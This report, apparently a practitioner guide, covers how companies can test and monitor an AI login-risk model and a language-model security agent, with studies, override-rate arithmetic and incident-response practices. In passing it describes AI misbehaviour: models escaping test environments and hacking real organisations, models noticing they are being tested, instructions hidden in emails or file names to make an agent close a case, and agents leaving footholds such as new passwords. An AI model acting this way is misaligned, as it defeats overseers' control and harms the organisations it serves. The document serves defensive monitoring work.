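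Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance, according to the same research summary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra work. If confirming a suspension takes one click and reversing it takes a ten-field form, reviewers will leave some innocent users locked out.

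### Alert fatigue

Reviewers can develop alert fatigue and stop examining cases properly, just as engineers can when they get too many false alarms about a model. The login model's review band creates this risk. If 2% of the 500 logins are hostile, an analyst who reviews 24 a day sees a real attack only about every other day.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) had 148 people investigate two alerts, some with an AI assistant and some without. It scored each investigation by how many of seven expected steps the participant covered. From the first alert to the second, that score fell by 29% without the assistant and by 16% with it. On the two alerts, 97% and 85% of participants with the assistant reached the right conclusion, compared with 68% and 63% of those without it.

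Those are large benefits, but the study is limited evidence about fatigue, because the second case may have been harder and two cases are far less work than a night shift. The Alliance also ran the study with Dropzone AI, which makes the assistant. The Alliance's summary gives no separate result for when the assistant's advice was wrong, which is where automation bias would appear.

### Do people lose the skill?

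If reviewers rely on the login model for years, they may forget how to work without it. There is little direct evidence of this from security. In *Skill or Shortcut?*, Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026) studied six years of student cybersecurity competitions. After AI tools became common, returning students improved at nearly half the rate of earlier returnees, though newcomers arrived better prepared than before. Students using AI to solve puzzles are doing a different task from analysts checking a model's verdicts, so this finding is at most a warning.

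Medicine has closer tests, with conflicting results. *Augmentation or erosion?* covers a Polish study of doctors who examine the bowel for growths. After they began using AI in some examinations, their detection rate in examinations without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after AI use. They found no significant loss of skill after the AI was removed, and no lasting gain. But their estimate for the less experienced doctors is imprecise enough that a drop of nearly five percentage points remains possible. As a simple precaution, the company using the login model could have each analyst judge some cases every week without seeing the score.

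### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, police officers drew their guns on a 16-year-old pupil at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, and handcuffed him. Omnilert, a gun-detection system that analyses images from the school's cameras, had raised an alert when he was holding a bag of chips.

People had already overruled the system by then. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this sequence:

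| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19:04 | Omnilert sends an alert for review |
| 19:05–19:06 | Two school safety officials and a county police employee review it and cancel it |
| 19:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 19:23 | The first officer arrives |

This account comes from the school system, but the state's Inspector General for Education also found that staff had cancelled the alert, The Banner reports. The alert had gone to 15 people, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image on a phone. The cancellation came as another text, which the principal noticed only after police had cleared the school grounds.

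The reviewers reached the right answer in two minutes, but their decision did not stop the process already under way on other people's phones. Under the school's rules, only the safety office was supposed to call the police, and the principal received the alert only for information. The Inspector General could not confirm that staff had received the training the school described, because there were no attendance records.

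Police could have caught the mistake too. After searching the pupil, several officers viewed the alert image and concluded that the object looked more like a bag, according to WMAR-2 News. By then they knew there was no gun, which makes such an image easier to interpret.

The Inspector General recommended training twice a year, a review of how many people receive alerts, and use of Omnilert's app instead of text messages. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the school system accepted the recommendations and had already retrained administrators in November. Changing the software would probably do more than training. Omnilert could send alerts only to the reviewers until they confirm them, or replace the image on every phone with a cancellation notice. Waiting for confirmation would delay a principal's warning of a real gun by a minute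 or two. But fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 required a call to the police, so principals have received many false ones.

The login model could fail in the same way if the help desk reinstated a user in one system while the email and remote-access systems kept their own copies of the block. A reversal has to reach every system that received the original order.

### What override rates can and can't show

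The override rate is the share of the model's decisions that people reverse. Companies like it because it needs no labels, but the same rate can come from very different reviewers. Take the 190 daily suspensions again:

| Reviewer | Innocent users freed, of 100 | Attackers let back in, of 90 | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 95 | 9 | 55% |
| Tosses a coin | 50 | 45 | 50% |

A low override rate is just as ambiguous. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), analysts at a working security centre reused an AI companion's output in their closing reports in more than 90% of cases. The output may have been good, and the study found that analysts who had shaped the companion's behaviour trusted it more, but analysts in a hurry would have reused it just as often.

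When errors are rare, catching them barely changes the override rate either. In Bono's trial, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts overrode about 16% of its verdicts that an email was harmless. The rate would have been 18% if they had caught every wrongly cleared email and 13% if they had caught none.

The override rate is still useful for comparisons. If one analyst reverses 50% of suspensions and a colleague with similar cases reverses 5%, at least one of them is doing the job badly. A rate that falls steadily through the night shift suggests fatigue. To learn whether the overrides are right, the company has to compare them with later labels and report both the share of wrong suspensions that reviewers reversed and the share of correct suspensions that they reversed.

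### Planted errors and drills

Planted errors measure those two figures directly. Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes systems that insert stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs into pictures of real bags. Many countries require these systems, which give screeners practice with objects that almost never turn up and identify screeners who miss too many. Some of the images look unrealistic, which could weaken the training. It could also make the test too easy if screeners learn to spot the fakes.

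The login model's company could copy Bono's method and plant dummy cases with wrong verdicts in the review queue, some hostile and some harmless. With one planted case in every 20, the team would see about 25 a day. It takes about 60 to measure a catch rate of around 80% to within 10 percentage points, so the company could measure the team's rate in three days. Measuring a single analyst's rate would take about ten weeks. The company should tell analysts that planted cases exist and, as with planted attacks, keep them out of its live records.

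Stopping the whole system needs a different test, because a reviewer who judges every case correctly may still not know how to turn the model off. The company can pick a night shift at random, tell the analyst on duty that suspensions have tripled, and time how long it takes for the fallback to start handling test logins instead of the model. It can also send a dummy alert, cancel it, and count how many recipients still act on it.

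## What changes when the security model is a language-model agent?

Reviewing the 500 doubtful logins a day would take 21 analysts, so the company might give the work to a language-model agent. An agent does more than the login model, which only produces a score. It receives a case as text, chooses which logs to search, reads the results, searches again if necessary and writes a verdict. It then closes the case, passes it to an analyst, or acts, for example by suspending the account or isolating the user's laptop. In two tests from autumn 2026, agents with common designs closed more than a third of the alerts that pointed to real attacks.

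### How well do agents judge alerts?

High scores on small tests are weak evidence that an agent is accurate. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes an agent that checks how important the affected machine is and whether anyone has reported the file or address as hostile, then escalates or closes the alert and gives its reasons. It judged all six test alerts correctly, but an agent that was right only 61% of the time would get a perfect score on about one in 20 such tests. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 correctly judged 98 of 100 alerts in one collection and 34 of 35 in another. It caught four of the five attacks in the second collection, which is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from 28% to 99%.

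That test gave the models the relevant recording of network traffic, but an agent in a security team has to find the evidence itself. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested this harder task by replaying four days of recorded activity into a searchable log system. Each agent started from a single alert. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 belonged to an attack.

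*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* used a language model to filter alerts from other detectors. The model cut false alarms from about 33 a day to three, but it also removed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks the detectors had found, so those attacks no longer appeared in the analysts' queue.

| Test | Attack alerts | Wrongly closed |
|---|---|---|
| *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, GPT-5, first collection | 50 | 4% |
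| The same, second collection | 5 | 20% |
| *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* | 59 | 36–53% |
| Tsegai and colleagues, five common designs | 225 | 40–70% |
| Tsegai and colleagues, their own design | 225 | 3% |

If the agent did as well on the company's 500 doubtful logins a day, ten of them hostile, as the filter in *Dynamic Reasoning*, analysts would review about 55 cases a day instead of 500. At $40 a review, that would save about $18,000 a day. But the agent would also let in an average of 3.6 to 5.3 attackers a day, which would cost $18,000 to $26,000, so it would at best break even compared with reviewers who make no mistakes.

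The agents in Tsegai and colleagues' test often closed alerts because they had found nothing. When searches for surrounding activity returned no results, four of the five common designs closed at least 88% of the attack alerts. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched in the wrong place. In the team's own design, one agent proposes a verdict, a second challenges it and a third decides. Closing an alert requires stronger evidence than escalating it. This design sent 18.4% of alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other designs, but few of these were wasted because 18% of the alerts were attacks.

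The test covers a narrow range of attacks, though. Two detection rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that escalated every alert from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, better than any agent in the study. The results are therefore useful for understanding how agents investigate, but of little use for estimating how many stolen passwords an agent would catch.

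None of these tests measured an agent in a working security team. Even so, *AI-assisted detection is easy to trust. AI-led containment isn’t* (2026), a sponsored article in Cybersecurity Dive, reports a survey in which 91% of security practitioners planned to give AI more autonomy in 2027.

### Why watching scores isn't enough

An agent may write that it is 90% confident, but it generates that number the same way it generates the rest of its text, and the next run may produce a different one. Rao and colleagues point out that such a system can behave differently, sometimes vastly, when given the same input twice. One run might search the remote-access log and find the attacker, while another might close the case before searching the log.

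Small changes in accuracy per step also add up over a long investigation. If a case takes 12 steps and any mistake spoils the verdict, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time gets 89% of cases right. At 98% per step, it gets 78% right. Real agents can recover from some mistakes, so the effect may be smaller.

The agent's behavior can also change while the logins stay the same. The provider may update the model without changing the product name. An engineer may add a sentence to the agent's instructions, or a colleague may upload a handbook page saying that hotel logins are normal in January. If a supplier renames a field in the remote-access log, every search on the old name comes back empty, and the agent may start closing alerts about real attacks. Comparing this week's logins with last week's would reveal none of these changes.

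A provider's safety filters can also block the model's answers. *Trident* tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 1,000 reports of how files behaved. The model returned a "prohibited content" error for three of them, and all three files were malware. If a company's software treated a missing answer as "no threat found", it would let those files through.

The company should fix the agent to a dated version of the model where the provider allows it, and record the model version, instructions, tools and retrieved documents with every verdict. Providers eventually retire old versions, so fixing the version lets the company choose when to change but not avoid changing. Any such change calls for the revalidation described earlier, because the last test was of a different agent.

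### Rerunning the same cases

The company can detect unannounced changes by running the agent every day on a fixed set of old cases, say 200 attacks and 200 harmless logins. It should report accuracy separately for each group, because overall accuracy can hide missed attacks.

To build the set, the company needs a frozen copy of everything the agent might search, because logs expire. The agent mustn't be able to look up the old tickets, which contain the answers, and its suspensions must apply only to dummy accounts. The cases should also arrive through the normal queue, since Rao and colleagues note that some models can detect when someone is testing them.

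The result will vary from day to day even if nothing has changed. Two identical runs are enough for a first estimate of how much. Let *u* be the share of cases on which they disagree. Suppose two agents both catch 90% of the 200 attacks. The first always catches 170, always misses ten and catches each of the other 20 half the time, so *u* is 5%. The second has a 90% chance of catching any of them, so *u* is 18%. The number of runs needed to detect a drop of *D* on *n* cases is about

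runs = 9.2 · *u* / (*n* · *D*²)

The variance of an average over *R* runs is *u* / (2*nR*). The 9.2 comes from setting the alarm three standard deviations below a well-established baseline and requiring a 90% chance of detecting the drop.

| Share of the 200 attacks caught | Runs needed, *u* = 5% | Runs needed, *u* = 18% |
|---|---|---|
| Falls from 90% to 80% | 1 | 1 |
| Falls from 90% to 85% | 1 | 4 |
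| Falls from 90% to 88% | 6 | 21 |
| Falls from 90% to 89% | 23 | 83 |

A single daily run would therefore usually reveal a serious failure by the next morning. After a planned change, the company can do 21 runs at once, a total of 4,200 attack investigations, which would cost $2,100 at 50 cents each. Looking for a one-point drop in the less consistent agent would cost about $8,300, which is hard to justify for every edit to the instructions.

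However many times the company tests the agent on the same 200 attacks, its detection rate on similar attacks in general remains uncertain by about four percentage points either way, because the test has too few cases. The company should add newly discovered attacks every month and keep the old ones for comparison.

The detection rules that a language model wrote for *Trident* avoid much of this variation, because ordinary software applies them. Judging files one at a time, Gemini caught 96.2% of malware but flagged 8.8% of harmless files. It called one harmless program malware partly because the program changed internet proxy settings. When the researchers turned that suspicion into a rule, the rule matched 158 of 7,006 harmless files, so they could reject it. Of the 13,998 rules the model wrote, 8,648 passed all the checks, including a requirement that they match no harmless file from the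 first month. Combined with a conventional detector and Gemini's opinion on files, the rules wrongly flagged 0.03% of harmless files over the following year. Fixed rules give engineers something stable to test, though an agent can't reduce every investigation to them.

### What to count while the agent works

Daily counts of the agent's actions need no labels and can reveal problems, such as a broken log feed, that affect only live cases and so can't be found with the fixed set.

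| Measure | What a change could mean |
|---|---|
| Searches and records per case | The agent investigates less before deciding |
| Closed cases in which every search came back empty | A log feed or search tool has broken |
| Accounts suspended and machines isolated | The agent acts more readily, or an attack is under way |
| Actions that staff reverse | The verdicts have got worse, or the reviewers have changed |
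| Cases without a verdict | A tool has failed, or the provider's filter has blocked the material |

The second measure is probably the most useful, because the agents in Tsegai and colleagues' test often closed alerts after searches that returned nothing. Four of the five designs also retrieved fewer records before closing an alert than before escalating one.

The share of the agent's verdicts that analysts agree with is easy to measure but hard to interpret. Only ten of the 500 doubtful logins are hostile, so an agent that closed every case as harmless would agree with a perfect analyst 98% of the time. Analysts also don't judge by a fixed standard. *REFINE* (2026), a paper on alert triage, treats changing criteria as a more basic problem than heavy workloads, and cites interviews showing that managers and analysts disagreed. The company should have two analysts judge the same sample without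 seeing the agent's verdicts. If they agree with each other on 85% of cases, an agent that agrees with them 85% of the time may be no worse than another analyst.

It also matters which way the agent errs. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) argues for fewer wrong verdicts even if more cases end as "uncertain". A company that rewarded its engineers for the share of cases closed without an analyst would encourage them to accept more wrong verdicts in order to have fewer "uncertain" cases.

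### Testing for bias by changing one detail

The login model isn't given users' names, but an agent reads names, job titles and messages in several languages, any of which could influence its verdict. The company can test this by copying 200 cases and changing one detail in each copy, such as the name on the account or the language of the user's explanation. A native speaker should check the translations, because a clumsy translation can look like phishing.

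Some verdicts will differ by chance. If identical runs disagree on 5% of cases, about ten of the 200 pairs will differ even if the name has no effect, and the differences should go both ways. If the agent was harsher on the same group of names in nine of those ten, chance would be an unlikely explanation, since a split that uneven in either direction happens by chance in only about one in 50 tests. Running each pair several times would reveal smaller effects.

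This test isolates the effect of one detail. Comparing error rates between groups is still necessary, because an agent that ignores names could treat staff abroad unfairly based on their working hours.

### Can a second model check the first?

People can't read 500 investigations a day, so many companies will want a second language model to grade them. The grader would check whether the agent searched the right logs and whether the evidence supports the verdict. Rao and colleagues list how to balance automated and human-checked monitoring among the field's open questions.

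The closest evidence comes from Tsegai and colleagues, who compared ways of reviewing a verdict before it takes effect. When the agent reviewed its own work within the same conversation, it corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 right ones wrong. It did worse when it wrote and answered checking questions, correcting 25 wrong verdicts and making 132 right ones wrong. In the team's own design, a separate judge corrected 31 wrong verdicts and made no right ones wrong. A grader should therefore start from the evidence instead of continuing the agent's conversation, though a grader built on the same model may still miss the same errors.

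The grader needs an error rate of its own, which only people can supply. Let *s* be the share of bad investigations that it flags, *f* the share of good ones that it wrongly flags, and *m* the share of all investigations that it flags. The agent's real error rate is then

error rate = (*m* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

If *s* is 90%, *f* is 5% and the grader flags 13% of investigations, about 9% are bad. But if analysts estimated *f* by finding five false flags among 100 good investigations, its true value could be from about 2% to 11%, and the agent's error rate could be from 2.5% to 12.5%. The company needs a larger sample before it can use the grader to measure the agent's error rate, though a smaller one may be enough to detect a sudden change.

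A provider's update can also change the grader. If *f* rose from 5% to 8%, the share of flagged cases would rise even though the agent worked as well as before. The company should keep the grader on a fixed version, avoid updating it at the same time as the agent, and have analysts recheck a sample every month.

### The October 2026 practices

Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). Three of its ten voluntary practices apply most directly to a company that runs a security agent.

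**Validating and securing the monitors.** Testers could have a copy of the agent attempt something forbidden, such as deleting a log, and check that an alarm goes off. The monitor's records should be stored where the agent can't alter them. Johnson reports that the agencies caution against relying solely on AI systems to watch other AI systems. The president of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, told Congress that the leading AI companies do this almost entirely because of the volume of data. A company with 500 cases a day has less reason to do so, since people can read a sample.

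To stop unwanted activity, the agencies advise building ways to block, contain or terminate an agent quickly. They also advise setting out the response to defined scenarios in a policy that software can enforce. In practice, the company should cut off the agent's credentials instead of instructing it to stop, and cancel any pending commands. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises customers to capture the evidence, revoke the credentials and announce the quarantine, with dependent processes switching to a safe fallback. It also recommends testing this procedure every quarter.

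The company should verify that the agent is contained before restarting it. An agent with wide access could have left something behind, such as a new password or a scheduled task. The agencies want organisations to find and restrict such footholds before an incident, and the company should search for them again afterwards. It should also confirm that the agent can reach only the systems it needs. AWS recommends that more than one person authorise the restart, and Johnson says the agencies want executives involved in such decisions once they know the risks.

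### How far do the practices reach a company that only uses an agent?

NIST, NSA and CISA wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but they say the practices "may also apply to deployers" of such agents. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, says the main concern is unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards. NSA (2026) goes further in its press release and strongly encourages every organisation that uses the technology to adopt the practices. An agent that hunts for intruders all night with an administrator's powers is much closer to the kind of agent the practices were written for than one that spends two minutes on each doubtful login.

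The practices also leave out the two most likely failures of a security agent. They concern "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the operator's limits. This excludes ordinary mistakes, such as wrongly suspending a user when the agent has the authority to suspend users. It also excludes actions that an attacker induced, although security agents constantly read text that attackers write, such as emails and file names, and an attacker can hide an instruction there to close the case. The NSA's press release uses a looser definition, actions "outside of the user's intent", which would arguably cover such an attack. The company will need to stop the agent either way, so its response should not wait for someone to settle which definition applies.

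IR 8621, NIST's report on its May workshop, has a wider scope. It covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, so both of the missing failures would count. But the report mainly identifies work still to do, including updating SP 800-61, NIST's general guide to incident response, and finding better ways to monitor systems and collect evidence. In an abstract also published by NIST (2026), Robert Saul of AWS, one of the speakers, argued that organisations adopt AI faster than they update their incident plans, and that every phase of a plan needs rethinking when the target of an attack is a model or an agent.

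How the provider and customer divide responsibility matters most after a model update, but NIST has left that question for later. The company can settle part of it in its contract by requiring the provider to give notice of model changes and to keep the old version available until the company has rerun its fixed set on the new one.
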